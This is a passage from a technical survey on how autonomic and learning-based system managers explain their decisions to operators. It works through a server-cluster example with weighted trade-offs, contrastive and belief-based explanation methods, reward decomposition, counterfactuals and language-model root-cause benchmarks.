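A manager that refers a conflict to the operator has to explain the conflict, the options and their likely results before the operator decides. Afterwards, only the operator knows the reason for the choice, unless the manager prompts for it and records the answer. Referral also takes time, and Charalambides and colleagues warn that leaving run-time conflicts to people could be catastrophic for traffic that cannot tolerate delay. As a compromise, the cluster's manager could throttle at once and ask the owners to confirm or change the choice later.

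### The throttling decision

Suppose the cluster's manager uses a utility function in the form of a penalty, where lower is better. It takes the proportion by which each goal overshoots its limit, and weights power 3 and latency 1. With P for power in watts and L for latency in milliseconds, the formula is:

penalty = 3 × max(0, P − 900) / 900 + 1 × max(0, L − 200) / 200

| Setting | Latency | Power | Latency overshoot | Power overshoot | Penalty |
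|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 340 ms | 500 W | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Two servers at full speed | 180 ms | 950 W | 0 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Two servers, throttled | 230 ms | 880 W | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The manager throttles both servers because 0.15 is the lowest penalty, but only by a small margin. If w is the weight on power, full speed has a penalty of w × 50/900, which equals 0.15 when w is 2.7. Below 2.7, the manager would run both servers at full speed. A message to the operator could read:

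"Both servers are throttled. At the current load, no setting meets both the latency goal and the power goal. Throttling gives a latency of 230 ms, which is 15% over the limit, and keeps power within its limit at 880 W. Full speed would give an estimated 180 ms but use 950 W, about 6% over the power limit. The manager weights a power overshoot three times as heavily as the same percentage overshoot in latency. The decision was close. If the power weight were below 2.7 instead of 3, both servers would be running at full speed."

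The word "estimated" matters because the manager has not run the servers at full speed under this load. If they would use 944 W at full speed instead of 950 W, the penalty would be 0.147 and throttling would be the wrong choice by the manager's own weights.

### Trade-off explanations for planners

The cluster has three settings to compare, whereas a robot planning a route may have thousands of alternatives. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method for choosing which of them to mention. It works with Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities. Their robot crosses a building and tries to keep down its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion into private areas. The planner minimises a weighted sum of these costs:

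C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ QAᵢ(s, a)

QAᵢ is the expected amount of cost i when the robot takes action a in state s, and kᵢ is its weight. To explain a plan, the program solves the problem again for each cost, looking for a plan that does noticeably better on that cost. It considers only plans that can't be improved on one cost without getting worse on another. If it finds one, it uses a template to report what the robot could have improved and by how much, what would have become worse, and that the gain was not worth the loss. If it finds none, it reports that the plan already has the best possible value for that cost.

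Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a total would be meaningless. The program instead reports the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive. Other researchers explain learned controllers in a similar way, by splitting the reward into a separate part for each goal.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people recruited from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded seven whose answers showed they had misunderstood the task. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. The route was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with weights that did not match those prices. All participants saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and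 50 of the remaining 99 also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. Each person judged three routes, which gave 297 answers.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. For a typical participant and question, its statistical model implies the following chances of a correct answer:

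| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's weights match the price list | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's weights differ from the price list | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, participants did worse than chance at recognising a plan that did not suit the given preferences. With explanations, they would still miss about one such plan in four. Their confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they were no less confident when the robot's weights were wrong, so they had little sense of which judgements to doubt.

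The benefit is substantial, most likely because participants without an explanation had to find better routes themselves to judge a route, whereas the explanation gave them alternatives they could price. The study shows that people can use such explanations to check a plan against a price list. But the experimenters assigned the preferences, so it did not test whether people could write a list that reflected their own wishes.

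### Whether weights express what people want

Kephart reports that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify, and argues that the functions will not be truly useful until there are good methods for eliciting preferences. Slides from IBM Research (2011) list service agreements, preference elicitation and simple templates as sources of utility functions. The source of a weight affects how well it can justify a decision. If the cluster's owners pay a fine for slow responses and a surcharge above 900 W, they can derive the weights from the fine and the surcharge. If the weight of 3 came from a template, perhaps nobody has considered whether it suits the owners.

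Owners can judge a weight more easily when it is stated as a rate of exchange. In the cluster's formula, one millisecond over the latency limit counts as much as 1.5 W over the power limit. The manager could ask the owners whether they would accept an extra 30 ms to avoid an extra 45 W. Their answer would help show whether they agree with the weight, which a rating of power's importance from 1 to 5 would not.

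A constant exchange rate may still be wrong. If a circuit breaker trips at 900 W, the owners want a strict limit with no trade-off with latency. They might also consider one large overshoot much worse than several small ones, and then the formula should square the overshoots. With the same weights of 3 and 1, the penalties would be about 0.009 for full speed and 0.023 for throttling, so the manager would choose full speed. The statement "Power matters three times as much as latency" is therefore compatible with either decision.

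Some preferences cannot be expressed by any choice of weights. The planner in Sukkerd and colleagues' study adds up the full amount of each cost, with no threshold below which a cost stops counting. Suppose the cluster's manager did the same, with a cost of a for each millisecond and b for each watt. Compared with one server, throttling saves 110 ms and uses 380 W more, so its total cost is lower only if a is more than about 3.5 times b. Compared with full speed, it adds 50 ms and saves 70 W, so its total cost is lower only if a is less than 1.4 times b. No weights meet both conditions. Owners who preferred throttling could therefore never get it by adjusting the weights, yet each explanation would attribute the choice to the weights rather than to the way the planner adds up costs.

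### Making an arbitrary weight look justified

With a power weight of 3, the robot's template applied to the cluster would produce roughly, "Full speed would cut latency by 50 ms but add 70 W, and the gain in speed is not worth the extra power." With a weight of 2.5, the manager would choose full speed, and the template would produce, "Throttling would save 70 W but add 50 ms, and the saving is not worth the delay." Both explanations sound like considered judgements, and both are faithful because the weights did determine the choice. But "not worth" only restates the weight and gives no reason for it.

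In the user study, explanations helped participants reject unsuitable plans as well as accept suitable ones, with no significant difference between the two, so the wording did not simply persuade them that the robot was right. However, participants had a price list to check the explanations against. An operator who has never decided how much latency matters has only the manager's weight to go by, and may adopt it because the message sounds reasonable. The study did not test that situation.

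The cluster's message partly protects the operator by including the alternative, the amounts and the point at which the decision would change. It should also state where the weight came from. If the message included "The power weight of 3 is a factory setting that the owners have not reviewed", the operator would know that the choice between 230 ms and 950 W is still open.

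## Answering an operator's why-question

The cluster's knowledge base traces the shutdown of server B through a sensor reading, a rule and an assumption, each with its own cause. Some defect made the sensor misread, somebody had a reason for writing the stop rule, and an engineer decided that A and B should share a load. A complete answer to "why is B off?" would include all of this, but an operator responding to a latency alarm needs only two or three of these facts. Which ones are useful depends on what the operator expected to see.

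Most why-questions are contrastive: they ask "why this rather than that?" *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) uses the standard terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative. The explanation for a fact depends on the foil. B is off rather than A because only B's sensor read above the limit. B is off rather than slowed down because the stop rule leaves no milder option. B is off rather than back on by now because the manager has not yet withdrawn its conclusion that B overheated. Each answer would be useless to someone with a different one of these foils in mind, and people often don't state the foil.

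### Desires, beliefs and valuings

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for selecting an answer. The algorithm applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. An earlier version answered "why did you do X?", and this one also answers "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the foil.

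The algorithm takes its answers from a goal-plan tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, and below each goal are the subgoals or actions that achieve it. Some goals require all their children, in a fixed order or in any order, while others require only one, which the agent chooses. An option can have a condition that must hold before the agent may select it. Every action has preconditions and effects.

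In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires the agent's own staff card or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but she has to be there. The shop's coffee is good but expensive.

An explanation is a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm omits goals that are only choice points, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee". Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out an alternative. Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over the other available options. The algorithm also omits any precondition that an earlier step guaranteed, so an agent that walked to the shop does not mention being there.

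Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card and it has money, but Ann is out. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors. The last two columns of the table show which remain when the question names a foil.

| Factor | Kind | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
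| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | – | Kept |
| It had its own card | Belief | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | – | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | – | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | – | Kept |

Winikoff works out the first foil. The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree where the agent could have chosen either option, which is the choice between the two cards. Everything above that point applies equally to both cards, so the algorithm removes it, and two factors remain.

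The last column follows from the same definitions, but the result is less impressive because all six factors stay. The agent chose between the kitchen and the shop at the top of the tree, so nothing lies above that choice. The six factors include Ann's absence, which has no bearing on why the agent avoided the shop. The algorithm therefore shortens an answer a great deal when the foil is close to the fact in the tree, but may not shorten it at all when the foil is distant.

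It also drops the preconditions of everything the agent did before X. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, arguing that someone who asks about X has presumably found nothing odd in the earlier steps. That is a fair assumption about a person who watched the agent, but an operator who learns of a shutdown from its effects may not have seen the earlier steps.

### Foils that nobody states

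If the question includes no foil, Winikoff's algorithm considers every valid one. A valid foil is an action the agent did not take but could have started with at some choice point, instead of the action in question. The algorithm removes a factor only if it would remove that factor for all of these foils. For the agent's own card, the valid foils include the colleague's card and the trip to the shop, so the answer again has all six factors. The method avoids guessing the wrong foil, but it loses the brevity that makes a foil useful.

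Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive answers on 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five children per goal. These settings imitate a published tree for a robot that makes pancakes. The comparison covered every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length once the full answer had more than about ten factors. Contrastive answers were also much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator and one for logistics. This is good evidence that the method scales to large trees when the question names its foil. The comparison did not cover questions with unstated foils, and counting factors does not show whether the right ones remained.

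Herbold and colleagues instead try to predict the one foil the user has in mind. Their system explains smart environments controlled by rules, and assumes a confused user expected some other rule to act. It scores each rule on four factors: how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that acted, whether this user wrote it, how often it runs, and how often the system has explained it before. Similarity is the number of conditions two rules share, divided by the number of different conditions across both. For example, one rule turns on the air conditioning if the room is above 25 °C, somebody is in it and it is summer. Another turns on a fan if the room is above 25 °C and somebody is in it. They share two of three conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

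The system picks the rule whose scores come closest to the best on every factor and fills in a template of the form "this happened instead of that, because these conditions held." A language model then tidies the grammar. The template lists all the conditions of the rule that acted, including those the expected rule shares, so the method filters less than Winikoff's algorithm. Herbold and colleagues showed that the method works in four test scenarios in an office laboratory, but did not measure how often it correctly identifies what a user expected.

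### Conflict, abduction and negation

Both methods above start from an action and look for alternatives to it, whereas *A Cognitive Approach to Relevant Argument Generation* (Dessalles, 2016) starts from the surprise itself. Dessalles wanted a minimal procedure that produces relevant arguments as people do in conversation, and reduced it to conflict detection, abduction (inferring a possible cause) and negation. In *A Decentralized Approach to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence for Autonomic Systems*, Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues (2020) adapted the procedure to systems whose knowledge is spread over many devices, and called it D-CAN (decentralised conflict-abduction-negation). They intended it for problems that an autonomic manager could not solve, or solved in a way that surprised the user.

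Houzé, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2021), in *Using Decentralized Conflict-Abduction-Negation in Policy-Making*, spell out the steps. Every proposition P has a necessity, ν(P), a number that is positive if someone expects or wants P to be true, negative if they expect or want it to be false, and zero if they have no opinion. A conflict arises when the observed truth of P contradicts the sign of ν(P), and its intensity is the absolute value of ν(P). For example, if an operator expected B to be running but it is off, the conflict is (B is off, −50).

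A coordinator sends this conflict to whichever component is responsible for the proposition. The component can reply in one of three ways:

- It proposes a cause. The conflict then moves to that cause, slightly weakened, and the coordinator sends it to the component responsible for the cause.
- It gives up, and the coordinator goes back to an earlier point to try another branch.
- It negates the proposition and proposes an action that would make the opposite true. The coordinator then looks for the consequences of that action, which may contain a new conflict.

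Applied to the cluster, with the intensities that Houzé and colleagues use in their own examples, a run could look like this:

| Component | Conflict it receives | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | (B is off, −50) | Possible cause: B was too hot |
| B's thermometers | (B was too hot, −45) | Gives up, because the second probe read 55 °C |
| Manager | (B is off, −50) | Another possible cause: B's sensor misread |
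| B's thermometers | (B's sensor misread, −40) | Confirms the fault but knows of no earlier cause |
| Manager | (B is off, −50) | Has no further cause, so negates the proposition and proposes starting B |
| Manager | (B is on, 50) | Finds a new conflict: the sensor would still read 95 °C and the stop rule would shut B down again |

The operator learns that a faulty sensor caused the shutdown and that restarting B will not help until somebody replaces the sensor or the manager stops relying on it. The second point comes from the negation, and Winikoff's algorithm has no equivalent because it explains only what the agent has already done.

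The second row shows a weakness, however. The manager shut B down because it had concluded that B was too hot. The thermometers' component checks whether B was too hot, finds that it was not, and abandons the branch. The search therefore discards a real cause of the shutdown, since a false conclusion can cause an action just as a true one can. The developers could keep this cause by adding the proposition "the manager concluded that B was too hot", which is true even though B was cool.

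The intensities limit how far a search goes. In the published examples, each newly proposed cause is five or ten points weaker than the conflict it should explain, and a component can ignore a request that is too weak to justify a demanding test. Someone who is not satisfied can ask again at a higher intensity. In one example, about a crime that followed fake news on social media, the platform refuses to investigate a request of intensity 45 but responds to one of 75. For B, a stronger request might justify starting the server without load to test the sensor. Limiting the search keeps answers short, but where the search stops depends on how insistent the question was, not on where the fault lies.

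Necessity also combines what an operator wants with what they expect. The same conflict would arise for an operator who thought B was running and for one who knew it was off but needed it back, although the first needs to know why it is off and the second mainly needs a way to restart it.

So far the support for D-CAN consists of worked cases. The original position paper presents several from smart homes, and the later paper presents two fictional ones, the crime and a car crash. A later variant, D-CAS, replaces negation with simulation, because a machine cannot simply deny an observation but can simulate an alternative. Dessalles noted that any validation of the procedure would depend on the quality of the knowledge available to it.

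### Explanation as a change in the listener's beliefs

A correct cause may still leave the operator puzzled. "B's sensor read 95 °C" explains the shutdown to someone who knows the stop rule, and is just a number to someone who does not. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, therefore define explanation relative to its recipient, who may be a person or another machine. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, restate the definition as follows. The listener A has a model M_A of how the system behaves and background beliefs B_A about the situation, but cannot derive the observed phenomenon T from them. The message X explains T if adding it closes the gap:

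M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. Sometimes the listener has a false belief rather than a missing fact, for example that this situation is like an earlier one with a different outcome. X then has to overwrite the false belief, and the account uses ⊕ instead of + for this.

*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) turns this view into an algorithm. In its example, a wind park's controller orders a turbine into normal operation, but the turbine starts adjusting its blades. The algorithm combines the controller's simple model of the turbine, the turbine's own detailed model and the assumptions of both, and requires both models to end in the same state. A solver checks whether these can all be true together. If not, the algorithm removes the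 turbine's conflicting assumptions one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, until the contradiction disappears. The removed assumptions are the explanation, which in this example is that the wind speed exceeds 100 metres per second.

This took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and 71.5 seconds for one with 31. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time use and plan to store explanations in advance for problems they can foresee. A second example, with a traffic controller and ten self-driving vehicles, took 0.6 seconds, so the length of the behaviour to be explained seems to matter more than the number of machines.

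Neither account deals fully with an explainer that misjudges its listener. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, make this possibility part of the definition. They write that α explains β to agent i if

[α]ᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

In words, once i has revised its beliefs to include α, it believes β and its beliefs are consistent. A separate definition covers when α explains β to the listener as far as the explainer can tell. The two can differ because the explainer may be wrong about what the listener believes or how the listener will revise those beliefs.

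Their example is a house with a hole in the roof and a wet floor after a rainy night. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom noticed the rain but does not know about the hole because he has been away. Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole, so each can work out why the floor is wet. If Mary forgets that Bob has seen the hole, she tells him more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and Bob still cannot explain the water. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing. A manager with incorrect information about whether its operator knows the stop rule can make the same mistakes.

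The definition fits Bob, who has not yet seen the wet floor, better than it fits an operator who can see that B is off. Someone who already believes β will normally still believe it after hearing any fact that doesn't cast doubt on it, so "the fan was serviced in May" would count as explaining why B is off. The account by Fey and colleagues avoids this because it depends on what the listener can derive, not just on what the listener believes. To use the definition by Shvo and colleagues for the cluster, the manager would have to choose a β that the operator does not yet believe, such as "the manager's rules required B to stop".

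Shvo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of explanation, which only has to make β seem possible to the listener. This would suit the correction about the sensor, because an operator who is sure that B overheated only needs enough reason to check the sensor before replacing the fan.

### Answering the wrong contrast

Suppose the operator knows about the shutdown and expected B to be running again by now, but asks only "why is B off?" A system that takes "left running" as the foil will answer with the 95 °C reading, which is true but does not address the delay in restarting B.

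Winikoff found a similar problem in a study with people. A robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the answer left out that the first side was done. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that. Participants preferred the full answer, and Winikoff suggests that they had not thought of throwing as an option. The contrastive answer also did not mention throwing, so they could not tell which question it answered. Considering all valid foils would help only if the tree contained the right one, and "the same action, but later" is not a separate branch.

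Herbold and colleagues' template includes the guessed foil, so the user can notice a wrong guess. But their ranking always selects a candidate, even if the user expected something that no rule could have done. They also leave to future work the case where someone has deleted the expected rule.

D-CAN always uses the negation of what happened as its foil, so it cannot select the wrong foil in this sense. But it also gives the same answer to an operator who expected B to slow down as to one who expected no change. The methods based on the listener's beliefs use whatever the listener's model predicts as the foil, so an outdated copy of that model produces the wrong contrast. If the copy happens to predict the shutdown, the system will detect nothing to explain.

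### Questions with a false premise

An operator might ask, "Why did you switch B off instead of moving its load to A?" when the manager did both. Winikoff's algorithm returns "I didn't" when asked about an action that never took place, but it has no reply when the named foil did take place. Its test for valid foils would detect this, since it excludes anything the agent has done. Winikoff uses that test only when the question names no foil, but a developer could easily apply it to named foils too.

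"Why did B's fan fail?" is harder to answer because it is not about an action and the fan is working. D-CAN would send the proposition to the fan's component, which would evaluate it as false, and the coordinator could report this to the operator. This works as long as the component is right. In the car-crash example, the manufacturer's software and engineering teams each report that they found no problem, and the coordinator moves on to the street lighting without checking their reports. Houzé and colleagues leave deception and mistakes to future work. If B had no second probe, its temperature component would confirm that B was too hot, and the search would end at the wrong cause.

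The method by Alkhiyami and colleagues cannot correct a false premise, because it treats the listener's assumptions as fixed and only looks for assumptions to remove among the explainer's. If the operator wrongly assumed that the manager restarts every server within ten minutes, the algorithm would search the manager's assumptions for whatever prevented the restart and leave the operator's mistake in place. The ⊕ in the account by Fey and colleagues is meant for this case. Shvo and colleagues also allow such a correction, since their listener can revise beliefs as well as add to them. In both accounts, the system must first find out that the operator holds the false belief.

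### Answers that satisfy the operator too soon

Winikoff's algorithm could produce the answer "B is off because it was above its safe temperature" if the developers had made "B is above its safe temperature" the condition for a shutdown. This answer is short, sounds complete and would probably end the conversation. It is faithful if the message presents the high temperature as something the manager believed. But the tree contains only the belief, not the evidence for it, so the algorithm cannot add that the belief rested on one sensor.

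The method by Alkhiyami and colleagues has a different gap, in that it returns only one minimal explanation even when there are several. The manager's reasoning depended on the reading of 95 °C, the assumption that the sensor was right, and the stop rule. Removing any one of these would leave B running, so each is a minimal explanation by itself. The weights determine which one the algorithm returns. With a high weight on the rule, the operator would be told that B is off because overheated servers must stop, with no mention of a sensor. Alkhiyami and colleagues leave finding all the minimal explanations to future work.

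Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate requirement, meaning that the explainer must believe what it tells the listener. This rules out "B overheated" once the manager has withdrawn that belief, but still allows "with B off, the cluster stays well within its power limit", which is true and might convince an operator that the shutdown made sense, although power played no part in the decision. To exclude such answers, the manager would have to choose α only from the recorded reasons for its decision. Another of their criteria for a good explanation, plausibility, can even favour the wrong answer. On one version, the best explanation is the one that changes the listener's beliefs least, and an operator who has seen many servers overheat and few sensors fail would have to change very little to accept "B overheated".

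Allowing follow-up questions can remedy this. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) replace the single answer with a dialogue in which the system needs no prior model of the listener. The listener can query a decision, and the system responds with a supporting argument. Either side can refute the other, and the dialogue ends when the listener signals understanding, even if they still disagree. For example, an operator could object that B feels cool to the touch, and the manager would have to respond to that evidence. In *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), the listener gives finer feedback by marking each statement in an explanation as understood or not, and the explainer updates its model of the listener.

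Both methods depend on the listener to notice that something is missing. An operator who accepts that B was too hot will signal understanding after the first answer, ending the dialogue before anyone mentions the sensor. The manager can prevent this only by stating, without being asked, the assumption that would have changed its decision if found to be false: "The manager relied on B's temperature sensor and did not compare it with the second probe before the shutdown."

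## Explaining learned controllers, and explanations written by language models

The cluster's manager can explain the shutdown by quoting the written rules and assumptions it reasons from, but a manager that learns its behaviour has nothing comparable to quote. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) describes how, with RL, action selection replaces analysis and planning in the MAPE-K loop, and the learned policy, which assigns actions to situations, replaces the knowledge base. In deep RL, the policy depends on a neural network, whose knowledge is spread over numerical weights that people cannot relate to particular decisions.

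If the cluster's manager had learned to switch off hot servers this way, its developers would find no stop rule in it and no recorded assumption about B's sensor. They would still have written the reward function, which weights latency, power and hardware damage. Feit and colleagues point out that this leaves room for human error, and a mistake in the reward is hard to trace through a controller that nobody can read.

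### Splitting the reward by goal

Their technique, XRL-DINE, divides the reward into channels, one for each goal, and trains a separate sub-agent on each channel. A sub-agent estimates how much reward its own channel would collect from now on if the system took a given action. The system adds up these estimates and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is channel i's estimate for action a in situation s. To make the channels easier to compare, XRL-DINE subtracts each channel's lowest estimate from its others. Suppose the cluster had a learned manager with channels for latency and power, and that their estimates matched the weighted penalties in the throttling example, with a minus sign. The display would then contain these values:

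| Setting | Latency channel | Power channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Two servers at full speed | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Two servers, throttled | 0.55 | 0.167 | 0.717 |

Based on the latency channel alone, the manager would have chosen full speed, but adding the power channel led it to throttle. This breakdown is faithful because the manager chose by adding up exactly these numbers. The numbers are still predictions, and the manager may have learned them badly.

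A manager that acts every few seconds would produce far too many such tables, so XRL-DINE picks out the important moments. It flags a decision when some sub-agent would have chosen a different action and that sub-agent's estimates for the available actions differ widely. It also marks points where every available action leads to a situation that a channel rates as clearly better, or clearly worse, than the present one. It finds these points by predicting the next situation with another neural network, trained on past events. Over 62,000 time steps, the share of decisions flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on the threshold for importance, so someone has to decide how much disagreement between goals deserves attention.

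Feit and colleagues tried the technique on SWIM, a simulated web application. Its controller can add or remove servers and adjust a "dimmer", which sets how many pages include optional content that takes a lot of computing, such as recommendations. The reward combined user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, weighted 4, 2 and 1. In one episode the request rate rose, and the controller cut the servers from ten to eight and the dimmer from 0.1 to zero. It then changed nothing for several steps, although the revenue sub-agent kept proposing another server. The display showed that user satisfaction contributed most to this inaction, but would not have been enough without a small contribution from running costs. A developer who thought the controller was giving up too much revenue would know which weights to reconsider.

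The technique works only with forms of RL that estimate the value of each action, and some modern controllers choose actions without doing so. Its displays are also hard to read when goals overlap or when actions take effect at different speeds. In SWIM, for instance, a new server takes time to start up, but the dimmer works at once. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested a later version with 54 software engineers in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. They write that the displays help people work out explanations but are not explanations themselves. In the shutdown of server B, for example, a channel for hardware safety could show that safety favoured switching B off, but it would not show that the 95 °C reading raised the estimate.

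### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation concerns the controller's observations and describes a situation, similar to the real one, in which the controller would have acted differently, such as "with a reading of 70 °C, B would have stayed on". Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers for *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and noted that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field.

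In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) put four such methods into one software library, EARL. They tested it on a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. A trained controller decides how many bikes to move and between which stations, based on 38 features such as the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. They chose 100 of the 306 situations that arose, preferring those in which the best action was much better than the worst, and used each method to look for a situation that would have led to a different action.

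GANterfactual-RL learns what typical situations look like from a large set of recorded ones, then alters the real situation to resemble those that lead to other actions. The three versions of RACCER instead use a simulator to search for situations that the system could reach in few steps, with high certainty, and by actions its policy would be likely to take. The basic version explores a tree of action sequences. RACCER-Advance looks for future events that would change the decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for a different past that would have changed it.

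| Method | Preparation | Time per answer | Physically possible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14 to 16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

All four found an answer in 99 per cent of the situations. The 82 per cent figure is generous because the researchers checked only three conditions, all comparing bikes or shortages with a station's capacity. A counterfactual could pass these checks and still contain more bikes than the city owns. The RACCER versions avoid such errors because every situation they return comes from the simulator.

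The last column may matter more to an operator. Even the basic RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. An operator told that the controller would have acted differently if a dozen features had been different cannot tell which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

A guarantee that a state is possible according to the simulator is also weaker than it sounds, because the simulator may leave out real faults. If a simulator of the cluster assumed that temperature sensors always work, B's sensor could never read 70 °C in the simulation while B was at 95 °C, or the reverse. The search would return "B would have stayed on if it had been cooler", and no answer could include the broken sensor.

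Developers can also avoid opaque policies from the start. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a policy people can read, such as rules or a decision tree, and 34 that train a readable model to imitate an opaque one. A manager with a readable policy again has a rule to cite. An imitating model can behave differently from the original in the unusual situations that operators ask about.

### Phrasing a cause and finding one

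Large language models can write explanations for either kind of manager from logs, metrics (regular measurements such as processor load) and traces (records of a request's path through the services that handle it). The model's task depends on what the system has stored. If the cluster's knowledge base links the 95 °C reading, the assumption about the sensor, the stop rule and the shutdown, the model only has to put these links into words without changing them. If the system has stored only log lines, the model has to reconstruct a cause afterwards. It would find a high temperature, a shutdown and slow responses, and "B overheated" would fit all three.

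Both results can read equally well, so an operator cannot tell from the wording which kind they have received. SHACR, the smart-home system, uses its language model both to decide which rules conflict and to explain the conflict.

*TSGuard* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o reconstructed the cause of a failure incorrectly. An AI workload in the cloud failed with the message that it could not open a network device. GPT-4o concluded that the hardware had probably failed and suggested confirming this with a standard diagnostic tool. On-call engineers found that a user had entered the wrong device in a setting. The suggested tool was unavailable inside the workload's containers even when everything was working, so a user who tried it and got an error might have taken the error as proof of broken hardware.

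How much a model has to find out also depends on the material it is given. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, built a test from incident reports published by engineers at five cloud services. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, but the reports still contain people's observations and their understanding of how the services interact. A good result would therefore not show that a model can find the same cause in raw logs.

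### Scores on cloud incidents

Researchers measure this ability on failures whose cause they already know. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an early result in which the best model solved about 11 per cent of cases, even when used in an agent built for the task. Scores have since risen a lot, but they vary greatly between tests.

In OpenRCA, a widely used test, an agent receives half an hour of records from a real system and must identify details such as the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used OpenRCA and a similar test, RCAEval, to evaluate GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. It averaged 51 per cent, while an agent designed for OpenRCA averaged 17 per cent with the same model. The researchers raised the average to 66 per cent with OpsHarness, their own addition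 to such agents, which collects lessons from past diagnoses and keeps only those that pass a check on other cases.

In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, models investigate incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, and lose points for naming extra causes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, recorded 754 staged failures in two applications so that every model could investigate the same evidence. *Incident-Arena* (2026) consists of 20 realistic tasks in keeping services running. Edge Delta, a monitoring company, has its own test, *RCA Bench*.

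| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA and RCAEval, average in Huang and colleagues' study | 66% | GPT-5.5 with OpsHarness |
| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | 47% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Cloud-OpsBench, online shop | 78% | GLM-5.1 |
| Cloud-OpsBench, train tickets | 68% | GPT-5 |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | 65% | GPT-6 Astra |
| RCA Bench | 100% | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |

The differences in score depend as much on the tests as on the models. GPT-5.5 scored 92 per cent on RCA Bench but only about 46 per cent on ITBench-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in one test but failed a third of those in another. None of these figures can be used to predict how often a model would be right about an unfamiliar cluster, and most of the models in the table already have stronger successors.

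Many of the failures come from not knowing the particular system. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent blamed a slowdown on network errors because their count had jumped the most. That count always jumped under load, and the real cause was an overloaded processor whose reading had changed much less. People make the same mistake. An on-call engineer at a large cloud provider blamed a database because its active sessions had dropped from 391 to 52, and learned half an hour later that repairing it had not helped. The cause was again an overloaded processor.

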